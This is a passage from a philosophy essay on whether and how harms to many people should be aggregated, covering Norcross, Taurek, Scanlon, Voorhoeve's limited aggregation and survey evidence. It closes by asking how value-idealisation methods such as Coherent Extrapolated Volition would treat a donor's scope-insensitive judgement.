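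Debunking a judgement is most convincing when it relies on a moral premise that the person already accepts. If a respondent believes that every bird matters, and learns that she named $80 because of a picture of one bird, she has reason to distrust the figure. Someone who refuses to push the man because she thinks people have a right not to be used has no such reason to distrust her refusal until someone shows that it depends on a feature she agrees is irrelevant.

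### A chain from death to headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, tries to show that anyone who denies that headaches could outweigh a death must give up something more plausible. Most people would agree that a mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache. Few would say that one sprain is worse than headaches for billions of people. So a lesser harm can sometimes outweigh a greater one if enough people suffer it, and Norcross argues that a series of such comparisons leads all the way from death to headaches. A short version runs:

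1. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations.
2. That many mutilations are less bad than some larger number of broken legs.
3. That many broken legs are less bad than some still larger number of mild headaches.
4. If A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C.
5. So one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches.

The fourth premise is transitivity. The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that 100 mutilations are worse than one death, 1,000 broken legs are worse than one mutilation, and 10,000 headaches are worse than one broken leg.

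| Less bad | Worse | What someone must believe to reject the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 100 severe mutilations | One death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the world |
| 100 severe mutilations | 100,000 broken legs | 100 mutilations are worse than any number of broken legs |
| 100,000 broken legs | 1 billion mild headaches | 100,000 broken legs are worse than any number of headaches |

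Someone who thinks 100 mutilations are too few can choose 1,000 instead, and the other numbers will increase accordingly. To break the chain, she has to say that at some link *no* number would be enough. Norcross doubts that anyone who considers the matter seriously believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds it even less plausible to break the chain further down, because then a harm short of death would be worse than any number of any lesser harms.

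We can reach the third link in small steps, without relying on an intuition about a billion headaches, which Broome would tell us to distrust. If replacing one broken leg with 10,000 headaches makes things worse whatever is happening to everyone else, then doing this 100,000 times makes things worse each time. Someone who agrees that the first replacement makes things worse but rejects the link must think that at least one later replacement does not, although it also replaces one broken leg with 10,000 headaches. Her ranking then depends on people whom the replacement does not affect, so she must reject separability.

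She could also accept every link and deny transitivity. The philosopher Larry Temkin does this, using a chain in which one person suffers all the pain. It starts with a very long life containing two years of excruciating torture. In each later life the pain is a little less intense but lasts twice as long, and each life seems worse than the one before. After 24 steps the pain is only that of a mild hangnail, but it lasts more than 32 million years. Temkin judges the torture worse than the hangnail and concludes that "worse than" is not transitive.

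Norcross thinks Temkin should give up the judgement about torture instead. Two years out of 32 million is equivalent to 2.6 minutes in an eighty-year life, and nobody can imagine having a hangnail for millions of years. Temkin replies that the chain might need only about a dozen steps, in which case the hangnail would last thousands of years, not millions. Norcross doubts that so few steps could get from torture to a hangnail with each step small enough to be convincing.

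Whatever we think of that dispute, transitivity is expensive to give up. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with what she had at the start and less money. She could avoid this by refusing some of the trades. Huemer has another argument that does not involve trading. Take someone who accepts every link in the table but also thinks a billion headaches are less bad than one death. She has to choose between these two combinations, in which every harm falls on a different person:

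- one death and 100,000 broken legs
- 100 mutilations and a billion headaches

On her view, the death is less bad than the mutilations and the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, so the death and the broken legs together are less bad than the mutilations and the headaches together. But she also thinks the mutilations are less bad than the broken legs and the headaches are less bad than the death, which implies the opposite. She can avoid the contradiction by denying that we can compare combinations part by part, because how much a headache counts may depend on what we are comparing it with. She would then need to explain when a headache counts.

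In his version of the argument, Yudkowsky thinks that one person should suffer fifty years of torture to spare an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. He builds a chain of cases in which each step makes the torture slightly shorter and multiplies the number of people who suffer it by 10<sup>100</sup>. The harm to each person shrinks so little at each step that the huge increase in numbers seems bound to make things worse.

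However, making the steps smaller can introduce an error. Broome (2025) points out in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that a quantity can keep falling forever without reaching a given level. Suppose death has a severity of 100 and a mild headache has a severity of 1. A chain could go from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, with each step half the size of the last. At every step, enough people suffering the slightly lesser harm could outweigh the harm before it, but the chain would never reach 50. So even if more people can always make up for *some* small reduction in severity, it doesn't follow that headaches can outweigh a death. Broome finds this mistake in Temkin's argument and in Derek Parfit's similar argument about population.

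This mistake does not arise in a chain with a fixed number of steps. If severity falls from 100 to 1 one point at a time, and the limit is 50, then some number of people with a harm of 51 can outweigh a death but no number of people with a harm of 50 can. This looks like an arbitrary threshold. Broome answers that the limit depends on what the harms are weighed against, so it might be 50 for one death and some other figure for two. No level of severity then has to be special in itself, and a tiny change in severity need not cause a sudden jump in how bad an outcome is. He suspects that people accept all the links because they confuse two similar-sounding claims. One is that for every harm there is *some* reduction in severity that larger numbers can make up for. The other, which the chain needs in order to reach headaches, is that there is *one* size of reduction that larger numbers can always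 make up for.

Broome has shown that someone can deny the conclusion and keep transitivity. But they still have to reject at least one link in the table, and they can't explain why it seemed true by appealing to vagueness or a mathematical slip. Dorsey (2009) accepts a more definite threshold, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life. Anyone drawn to this view has to decide how to weigh a risk of death. If even a tiny chance of death outweighs any number of headaches, nobody should drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, because driving carries a small risk of a fatal accident.

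### Small risks and certain deaths

People take small risks for small benefits all the time. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that this already commits them to letting headaches outweigh a death:

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run this risk than that they each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
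3. "Better than" is transitive.
4. So it is better that one person die than that five million people each have the headache.

On average, five of the five million people would die. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody would die is less than 1%, and the chance that at least two would is about 96%. Anyone who wants fewer deaths would therefore find the first premise hard to deny. Many people would accept the trade in the second premise for themselves, but across the whole group it means accepting one death, on average, for every 2,700 years of headache avoided.

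Societies make similar trades when they set speed limits. If no amount of convenience could outweigh a death, the United States would seem obliged to impose a national limit of 50 miles per hour or less. The comparison is imperfect because faster roads also get people to work and patients to hospital. Still, it is hard to believe that only benefits this serious justify each extra mile per hour.

One might object that accepting a risk differs from accepting a death. Imagine that the headache sufferers can each take a pill that works perfectly but carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. Each person can reasonably take it for her own sake, because she weighs her own headache against her own small risk, and nobody has to add up different people's headaches. But if the only cure requires the certain death of one man, Ed, he can't accept it for his own sake, since he would die to spare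 others a headache. On this view, the pill is justified because it is a good bet for everyone, and that justification doesn't carry over to Ed.

The objection explains why we might allow the pill and refuse to sacrifice Ed. It also fits another of Norcross's cases, in which Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town but will miss his train if he stops to save a drowning baby. Almost everyone thinks he must stop, however many people have headaches. Norcross uses this case to show that the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain our judgements, since Fred would not be killing the baby. But we would also expect this judgement if people object to abandoning a particular person to near-certain death and not to spreading small risks around.

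The objection is weaker if the question is which *outcome* is better. With the pill, about five people die, and with the other cure only Ed does. Even if it would be wrong to sacrifice Ed, one death may still be a better outcome than five. Norcross's premises are about which outcomes are better, so the wrongness of sacrificing Ed would not refute them.

Uncertainty about who will die may also be a matter of ignorance. Suppose five of the five million pills are deadly, the pharmacist has already assigned every pill, and a sealed envelope names the five people who will get the deadly ones. Nobody can change the assignments, so the programme must go ahead for everyone or for no one. While the envelope stays shut, each person knows only that she has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If opening it would make the programme wrong, then whether five deaths are acceptable depends on whether anyone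 has read a list. If opening it would make no difference, then it is acceptable for five people whose names we know to die so that the others avoid a headache. Someone who cares about what each person can reasonably accept will say that opening the envelope would make the programme wrong. She can argue that the five have a powerful objection once anyone can identify them, but it seems strange that they lose it if we take care not to look.

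Justifying a risk as a good bet for each person works only for people who stand to gain from it. Norcross points out that faster driving also kills children who never chose to travel by car and people who breathe the extra pollution without using the roads. Some of them benefit indirectly from faster transport, but probably not all of them gain enough to make up for their risk. If we still think the speed limit is acceptable, we seem to be weighing their deaths against other people's convenience.

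The premise about risk and headaches also has a weakness. Huemer cites a study in which people were more willing to wear seatbelts when told the risk of injury over a lifetime instead of the risk per trip. Many of us may accept a one-in-a-million risk of death because we treat it as zero. In that case, our willingness to take the pill might be another failure to compound small quantities, which the aggregator can't rely on while dismissing similar failures elsewhere. A careful person who knew exactly how large the risk was could still accept the trade, and the argument works best when addressed to someone like that.

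### Which departures the arguments reach

The argument about large numbers applies most directly to someone whose concern stops growing because she can't picture the victims. It may give the bird survey's respondents a reason to distrust their flat answers. It is weaker against Ana if she chose her square-root curve as a general principle and checked it on small numbers.

The chain from death to headaches doesn't apply to Ana either, because she accepts that enough small harms can outweigh a great one. If a death is a million times as bad as a headache, it takes just over a million headaches to outweigh it on the benchmark and just over a trillion on her curve. The chain and the argument from risk are objections to the view that *no* number would be enough, and neither shows how quickly value should rise with the number affected.

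These arguments also don't show, on their own, that someone should redirect the food convoy and let 100 people die to save 1,000. She may agree that saving the 1,000 is the better outcome and still think it wrong to cause the 100 deaths. A debunking argument could weaken her confidence if it showed that she was reacting to something she considers irrelevant. Norcross argues that killing can't be infinitely worse than letting die, because it would be absurd not to shoot one man if that were the only way to stop a bomb from killing everyone on Earth, including him. But a rule against killing could allow an exception to save humanity without allowing one to cure any number of headaches.

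The benchmark only compares equal harms. A person can follow it exactly for both headaches and deaths, judging two million of either to be twice as bad as one million, and still refuse to put headaches and deaths on a common scale. She would not be neglecting numbers. To convince her that a billion headaches could outweigh a death, someone would have to show that the two belong on the same scale, which evidence about how badly people picture a billion cannot show.

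## Arguments for keeping judgements that refuse to aggregate

The philosopher John Taurek doubted that we can add up harms to different people, even when the harms are equal. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he described six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Almost everyone thinks we should save the five. Taurek thought we had no duty to, and said he would toss a coin so that all six had an even chance.

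### A loss that nobody suffers

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* recounts Taurek's reply to the claim that five deaths are worse than one, which was to ask "worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only his own life, and nobody would lose five lives. David, the one person on the other side, would lose just as much as any of them. Taurek accepted that if a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, it would make sense to save five rather than one, because we want as much value as possible to survive. But with people, he cared about what each of them stood to lose, not about how much value they contained.

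He also argued from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restates this argument with two strangers, X, who will lose his life, and Y, who will lose an arm:

1. If the choice were Y's, he would be permitted to save his own arm and let X die.
2. What we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do.
3. So it can't be true that we ought to save X's life and not Y's arm.

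Few people would accept this conclusion, and the second premise is easy to doubt. Y may save his arm because it is his, but we have no such connection to either X or Y.

Tossing a coin also becomes harder to defend as the numbers grow. John Sanders points out that Taurek's reasoning would give one person and ten billion people the same fifty-fifty chance. But a person can reject this and still see some value in a coin toss. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends the view that numbers always count, but that the fairness of a toss can matter more when the groups are nearly the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

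The standard reply to Taurek, which T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm both developed, tries to show that numbers matter without adding up different people's losses. Suppose we can save either A or B, and we plan to toss a coin because their claims are equal. Then we learn that C is with B and that we could save them both. If we still toss the coin, we do what we would have done if C had not been there. C could fairly object that her life has made no difference to our decision. If it has to make a difference, it should break the tie, so we should save B and C.

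This is persuasive, but C's life could make a difference without settling the matter. A lottery could give A a one in three chance of being saved, and B and C together a two in three chance. In Taurek's case, David would then have a one in six chance. Saving the five outright results in one death, while Taurek's coin toss results in an average of three and the weighted lottery in an average of about 1.7. A defender of the lottery can say that C's arrival has improved the odds for her side, and that A shouldn't lose his whole chance because two other people happen to be together.

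Iwao Hirose's 2001 argument avoids this problem by comparing outcomes. If we are impartial, saving only A is as good as saving only B. Saving B and C is better than saving only B, since it is better for C and worse for nobody. So saving B and C is better than saving only A. Someone can reject this conclusion only by denying, as Taurek did, that one outcome can be better than another without being better for a particular person. The argument shows that saving more people is better than saving fewer, but not how much better, so Ana could accept every step and keep her square-root curve.

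### Complaints compared one at a time

Scanlon's wider theory, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains why someone might count lives but not headaches. On this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a group has no complaint beyond those of its members.

In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. Missing part of a match is not comparable to what Jones is going through, and no one person bears the viewers' combined loss.

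*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes a strict version of this method, pairwise comparison, which compares people two at a time and picks the option that makes the largest loss to any one person as small as possible. Taurek called this a natural way to think. But it requires us to save one person from death and leave a million paralysed, because no paralysed person loses as much as the one who would die. To avoid this result, Scanlon suggested that a harm might be less serious than death but still serious enough to be *relevant* to it, in which case the number of people who suffer it should count.

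Kamm had reached a similar idea through a case about a sore throat. We have enough medicine to save either A or B from a fatal illness. If we save B, there will be enough left over to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives, so we should still give A and B an equal chance. She agrees that we should cure it if nobody's life were at stake, but she thinks it is the wrong sort of reason for depriving A of his only chance of survival.

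### Limited aggregation as a procedure

Limited aggregation is the view that harms may be summed against a graver harm only if they are serious enough in comparison with it. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Kamm with first outlining how to combine adding up with one-to-one comparison, and Alex Voorhoeve with working the idea out in detail. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. For a choice between two groups, it works as follows:

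1. Give each person a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more she would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, and discard it if it is too weak to be relevant.
3. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims in each group, and help the group with the larger total.

A claim of strength s adds s to its group's total if s ≥ r × S, and adds nothing otherwise, where S is the strength of the strongest competing claim and r is the smallest fraction of S that counts as relevant. Voorhoeve doesn't give numbers, so this example assumes that a death has a strength of 100, a lost arm 10 and a headache 0.001, and that r is 5%. In each row, the other side is one person who will die, with a total of 100.

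| Group we could save instead | Does each claim count? | Group's total | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people from death | Yes | 500 | The five |
| 9 people from losing an arm | Yes | 90 | The one |
| 1,000 people from losing an arm | Yes | 10,000 | The thousand |
| 1 billion people from a headache | No | 0 | The one |

Without the second step, the headaches would add up to 1,000,000, the same as 10,000 deaths. The step prevents this however many headaches there are. Yet the same person would cure 1,000 headaches before ten, because headaches are relevant to one another.

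She can also accept every link in Norcross's chain from death to headaches, provided the harms in each link are close enough in severity to be relevant to each other. She denies only that the links determine what she should do when she must choose directly between a death and headaches.

### Where the line falls

Daniel Hausman asks why we should add up claims in some cases but compare people one by one in others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, answers with a test that resembles Taurek's argument about what people may do for themselves. The test is to imagine having the weaker claim and caring about yourself as much as morality allows. If you could then permissibly put your claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one, your claim is relevant. Paraplegia is relevant to death because a person may use his own resources to prevent his paraplegia,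 even if those resources could have saved a stranger's life. A headache is not, because he may not let a stranger die to avoid one.

Taurek took such permissions to show that a bystander is free to save either person. Voorhoeve uses them only to decide which claims go into the total, and holds that the bystander must still help the group with the larger total.

John Halstead objects that someone could invent endless rules of this kind to fit the verdicts she wants. Voorhoeve replies that fitting confident judgements is part of what justifies a principle, as long as the principle also fits other principles and ideals that we find attractive. Most moral philosophers argue this way, including Norcross, whose chain depends on judgements about sprains and broken legs. Still, a weakness of Voorhoeve's test is that it creates a conflict between two beliefs that many people hold together, that they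 may refuse to give up a finger to save a stranger and that no number of fingers is worth a life.

Hausman also doubts that anyone could run a health service this way, since every public system spends money on minor ailments while some patients die for lack of treatment. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes have serious complications, as when a cold leads to a lung infection. People may also pay more towards a service that treats their minor ailments, in which case treating these takes no resources from dying patients.

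In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness. The public was outraged that tooth capping came above treatment for fatal appendicitis. Voorhoeve sees this as support for limited aggregation, but people could have been outraged because the officials gave deaths too little weight, not because they weighed deaths against teeth at all. A Norwegian committee proposed giving more weight to severe cases. It would count a year of healthy life as three times as valuable for patients with a large health burden as for those with a small one, but enough capped teeth could still outweigh a life under that rule.

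### When adding something changes the verdict

Critics also object that limited aggregation makes choices depend on things that should not affect them. Suppose 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia, but lost fingers are irrelevant to a death. If we can prevent only the paraplegia or the lost fingers, we should save the fingers. If we then learn we could save the dying person instead, the fingers no longer count, and we should prevent the paraplegia. So an option we won't take changes which of the other two we choose. We would even have a reason to spend time finding out whether we could save the dying person, although we know we won't do it.

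Voorhoeve replies that ordinary duties behave the same way. You have a spare room but would prefer to live alone. That is permissible, although taking in an asylum seeker would be admirable. Then a friend asks to stay, and you remember promising to put him up. You may not break the promise just for privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. If you would rather house the asylum seeker than your friend, his request has moved you from living alone to taking in the asylum seeker, even though you turn him down.

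The analogy shows that the pattern is not absurd in itself, but it explains less well why the pattern makes sense in this case. The friend can understand why you broke your promise for something important. But the dying person dies in either case, and it is hard to see what he gains if a billion people lose their fingers out of respect for him. The defence also works only for judgements about what to do. It would be odd if which of two outcomes is *better* depended on whether a third was possible.

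Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) raises a problem about adding people to both sides of a choice between two groups. Group A is one person who will die, and group B is ten people who will each be severely impaired. Suppose the claim of the person who will die has a strength of 100 and each claim in B has a strength of 10.05, so B wins by 100.5 to 100. Now add one person with a mild impairment, of strength 1, to A, and a billion people with the same impairment to B. The billion don't count because they are competing with a death, but the person added to A does count because she is competing only with severe impairments. A now wins by 101 to 100.5, although B gained 999,999,999 more people with mild impairments than A did.

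This looks like a failure to treat people equally, and several philosophers have revised the procedure to avoid it. One revision compares every claim with the strongest claim on *either* side. In Tomlin's case, mild impairments then count for neither group, and B still wins. But suppose A is one person with a severe impairment of strength 10 and B is twenty people with mild ones, so that B wins by 20 to 10. If we add one dying person to each group, the mild impairments no longer count and A wins by 110 to 100, even though the two additions were identical and should have cancelled out.

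Victor Tadros proposed letting competing claims cancel. We match the strongest claims against the claims relevant to them, set both aside, and decide by the weaker claims that remain. Van Gils and Tomlin call their refinement of this idea sequential claims-matching. In Tomlin's case, the death roughly cancels the ten severe impairments, and the billion mild ones then outweigh the single mild one. But in Kamm's case, the method gives the answer she rejects. The two lives cancel, and A loses his even chance because C's sore throat is left over.

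Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation also fails when outcomes are uncertain. Using the same invented strengths, a one-in-a-million risk of death has a strength of 0.0001 if we discount it by its probability, so we should cure a headache, at 0.001, rather than remove the risk. If we make this choice a million times, each time with different people, we will cure a million headaches and let about one person die. A limited aggregator who saw the whole series in advance, and knew who would die, would have saved that person instead. She could decline to discount small risks, but then they would outweigh every minor benefit.

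Full aggregation avoids all these problems, but it lets enough headaches outweigh a death. Always helping the person with the strongest claim avoids the problems about added options and added people, but it lets one death outweigh any number of paralysed people. It also doesn't avoid the problem about risk. A headache gives someone a claim of strength 0.001, and the risk gives a claim of only 0.0001, so someone who follows this rule would also cure the million headaches and let about one person die.

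### What people say when asked

Since the case for limited aggregation depends heavily on judgements about particular cases, it matters whether people outside philosophy share those judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% said that some number of paraplegias should take priority over one young adult's life but that no number of headaches should. Only 4% said that some number of either should. However, most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and people interested in the topic were probably more likely to reply.

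Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) asked 389 people in a broadly representative British sample similar questions. Respondents advised a health service on whether to cure 100 people of a fatal disease or a larger number of a less serious condition. When the alternative was a nail disease that caused mild discomfort, 71% said no number of cures would be enough. When it was paraplegia, only 13% said so. When the researchers classified each person's answers as a whole, without penalising people who saw paraplegia as nearly as bad as death, 33% fitted limited aggregation, 12% fitted full aggregation, and 12% always put the fatal disease first.

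The other 44% fitted none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and 100 of the fatal disease. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some may agree with Taurek, who would allow a bystander to take the side of anyone who could permissibly save himself. But people may also say "equal priority" to avoid a painful choice. In an earlier American study by Damschroder and colleagues, 43% gave such answers when asked which group would benefit more, and 12% did when the researchers reminded them that the other group would go untreated.

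Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, found even more resistance to aggregation. They asked 77 Americans how many patients with a milder condition a hospital would have to cure before it should stop prioritising ten patients with a worse one. When the ten had fatal appendicitis, 94% said no number of people with a small, occasionally painful cyst would be enough, and 68% said the same about a benign brain growth that caused constant headaches. Overall, 58% of participants answered "no number" in some comparisons but not all, 39% in every comparison, and 3% in none. Kneer and Viehoff classify the first group as partial aggregators.

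The 58% is weaker support than it appears, because it would include someone who refused five of the six trade-offs. More than half of participants also said that no number of damaged knees could outweigh ten of the brain growths, although both conditions cause regular pain and neither is fatal. Some of them may only have meant that the sicker patients should be treated first.

Kneer and Viehoff also tested Kamm's sore throat case. In their version, a traveller has one dose of snakebite antidote and can save either of two women. Saving the second would also let the traveller cure that woman's husband of a mild headache. The study had 109 participants, and 55% of those who read this version said the traveller should toss a coin. When the traveller could instead protect the husband from a disease that causes a mild headache every week, 22% chose the coin and 67% chose to save the second woman.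 *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar result from 309 people, with 65% choosing the coin for the single headache and 37% for the recurring ones.

In another experiment in the same paper, 207 people decided where to shoot down a drone that would kill five civilians in either of two buildings. When one building had a beautiful garden, 54% tossed a coin, but when one was a landmark, only 18% did. More than 90% said that both groups had equally strong claims, even though many of them chose based on the landmark.

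These results are often taken as evidence that people treat small benefits as irrelevant, but they also fit the idea that people value a fair chance and will give it up for a large enough benefit. A weekly mild headache is hardly closer in severity to death than a single one. If it were irrelevant to a death, it should not have decided which woman lived, but two-thirds of participants let it decide. *Playing with Trolleys* reports a related pattern in rescue cases. People found saving the greater number clearly permissible, and often desirable, but rarely completely mandatory.

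Voorhoeve's test of relevance did less well. In Kneer and Viehoff's last experiment, 66% of 138 people said that no number of saved fingers could outweigh a life. But 41% of this group said that they would not have to sacrifice a finger to save someone from a burning building, which makes fingers relevant on his test. Among those who would let fingers outweigh a life, 60% said that they could keep theirs. Voorhoeve would expect a difference in this direction, but the link is weak, and a philosopher can reply that some respondents are wrong about what morality allows.

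A more basic reason for caution is that someone may answer "no number of headaches" because her concern for headaches levels off. If the most that any number of headaches could matter to her is less than one death, she will refuse the trade without having any idea of relevance. Researchers could tell the two apart by increasing the number of *deaths*, which none of these surveys did. Someone who thinks that enough lost arms can outweigh one death should, on limited aggregation, think that enough of them can outweigh a thousand deaths, because each arm is still being compared with one person's death. Someone whose concern levels off may accept the first trade but say that no number of arms is enough for the second.

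### Those close to us

People also depart from the benchmark when they favour their own children and friends. Bernard Williams argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose his wife. On this view, giving more to particular people is part of loving them, and a man who helped his daughter only when doing so produced the greatest total benefit would be a poor father.

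A utilitarian can explain some of this without giving up the benchmark. Parents know their own children's needs and are well placed to meet them, so the world probably goes better if they concentrate on their own. But a parent who accepts that explanation should be willing to let her child drown if she could certainly save two strangers instead. Most parents would not, and they do not seem confused about the numbers. They can agree that two deaths are worse than one and still deny that they must prevent the worse outcome.

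Samuel Scheffler made this idea more precise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, where he argued that people may give their own interests and projects some multiple of the weight they would have from an impartial standpoint. If a father counts his daughter as 20 strangers, he will save her over 19 strangers but not over 21. Although he is partial to her, he still adds up lives, so rescuing 200,000 strangers is worth a hundred times as much to him as rescuing 2,000.

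Defenders of partiality have to say which relationships matter, since people have used similar language to excuse indifference to foreigners or other races. Being a parent involves commitments that having the same skin colour does not. An argument for giving compatriots extra weight would also not justify giving foreigners' lives no weight, as Carla does. Nor would it justify favouring a hungry child because a charity printed her name and photograph, since a donor who has only read an appeal has no relationship with her.

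### Why none of this rescues the flat payment

The table compares these departures in their simplest forms. In it, a person with scope neglect judges each group by a typical victim, and a partial person gives extra weight to those close to her but otherwise follows the benchmark.

| Choice | Scope neglect | Limited aggregation | Partiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or 200,000 strangers from the same harm | About equally valuable | The larger group counts 100 times as much | The larger group counts 100 times as much |
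| One stranger's life or 1,000 strangers' arms | The life | The arms | The arms |
| One stranger's life or any number of headaches | The life | The life | The headaches, if there are enough |
| Her own child's life or two strangers' lives | Whoever is easier to picture | The two strangers | Her child |

Limited aggregation does not justify scope neglect in the bird survey, although the two agree about headaches. They disagree when the competing claims are equally strong. Each bird dying in an oil pond has as strong a claim as any other, so all the claims are relevant to each other, and the larger programme satisfies a hundred times as many. A limited aggregator might still have a good reason to pay the same for both programmes, such as a small budget, but that reason would not come from her view about aggregation.

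If she says that birds matter so much less than people that their claims are irrelevant to any human cost, then she should have offered nothing for either programme. Her $80 offer shows that the birds' claims do count against her money, so under limited aggregation she should add them up.

Strict pairwise comparison could justify her paying the same amount however many birds are at stake. If she compares her own loss with each bird's loss separately, she should give up no more to save 200,000 birds than to save one. But then she should also offer $80 to save a single bird.

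## How idealised values are constructed, and which judgements they trust

Suppose Dina hands her charitable giving over to an AI and, for simplicity, that she now offers exactly $80 however many birds a programme would save. The AI could pay $80 each time because that is what she said. Or it could idealise her values first and pay what she would offer if she knew more and thought more clearly. Methods of idealisation differ in how they treat her $80.

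### Advisers, equilibrium and extrapolation

On an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for Dina is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of herself would want for her. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed theories of this kind. The adviser wants things for Dina as she actually is, so the adviser may well want Dina to read a book about waterfowl, even though the adviser would learn nothing from it.

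The philosopher David Sobel worried that an adviser so far above an ordinary person might judge that person's life not worth living and recommend death. A reader commenting on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that Dina could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then see her as misinformed rather than hopeless.

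In reflective equilibrium, a method Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described, Dina works alone, adjusting her judgements and principles until they fit together. She might start out willing to pay $80 for either programme and holding the principle that every bird's death is equally bad. She could then change the price, change the principle, or add the belief that $80 is her fair share of the cost, not a measure of how much the birds matter. All three positions are stable so far, but more judgements may rule some out. If she also thinks that a government should spend no more on saving 200,000 birds than on saving 2,000, the fair-share belief can't fully explain her judgements.

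Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* counts both methods among the closest relatives of Yudkowsky's approach. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

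CEV extends this from one man and two boxes to everyone alive. The aim is to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had matured further in one another's company. An AI would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky intends this only as a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. According to Arbital, it is also far too difficult to be a good goal for the first very advanced AI.

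### One donor and four conditions

The conditions' effect on Dina's answer depends on why she gave it. Suppose she believes the survey and could afford to give more, but based her answer on a picture of one oil-soaked bird. When asked in general terms, she says every bird's death is equally bad, and she wishes her giving reflected that.

Knowing more about the birds would not necessarily change her answer, because she already knew how many there were. New facts could still raise or lower her answer if they changed how much good she expected a programme to do.

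Knowing more about herself is more likely to matter. Arbital describes someone who believes he wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of his heart, but would change his mind if he saw how bitter he felt towards people who wear them. Dina might also lose confidence in her $80 if she learned where it came from. She would learn that the number of birds had played no part in her answer, but not what part it should play.

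Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, helps people find better means to their ends. His example is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Dina might find a charity that saves ten times as many birds for the same $80. She would also notice that she is paying 4 cents a bird in one programme and 0.04 cents in the other. If her payments are supposed to show how much each death matters, she would see that they conflict with her principle, but thinking faster wouldn't settle which to give up.

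The condition that changes Dina's answer is being more the person she wishes to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Dina's wish to count every bird similarly gives the AI a reason to depart from her $80. To make her two payments proportional, it could keep $80 for 2,000 birds and pay $8,000 for 200,000, or keep $80 for 200,000 and pay only 80 cents for 2,000. Another donor might offer $80 for the same reason as Dina but wish to be someone who gives without counting, and this condition would not change that donor's answer.

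The effect of growing up further together is harder to predict. Yudkowsky includes it because people form their values partly by arguing and living with one another. If a hundred million households each paid Dina's $80, they would raise $8 billion, or $40,000 per bird in the large programme and $4 million per bird in the small one. People deciding together might conclude that they had offered far too much for the small programme. Idealisation can therefore move people towards the aggregative benchmark by making them less generous.

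These conditions may leave people with different curves. They could still agree that saving more birds is better, which would let the AI choose the larger of two programmes with the same cost, but they might not agree on how much to spend. Arbital compares this to a disagreement about pizza toppings, which an AI should leave people to settle for themselves. But birds die if the AI leaves the oil ponds uncovered because people disagree about the price. CEV extrapolates only living humans, so the birds count only as far as people care about them. Arbital replies that a minority who care strongly about animals could outweigh a majority who hardly care either way.

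Yudkowsky also proposes more caution when the actual person would struggle to understand the extrapolated one. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. By the same reasoning, an incomprehensible future concern for waterfowl might justify protecting them from extinction but not spending Dina's savings on them. But later in the same essay, he says that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs may not belong in the starting procedure, because they could make that procedure too hard to improve.

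### What gets the last word?

Dina has made a judgement about a case ($80 for either programme) and accepted a principle (every bird's death is equally bad). She may also have a view about how to correct her judgements, such as "if I ignored the number, go by my principle". When these conflict, an idealising procedure needs a way to decide between them.

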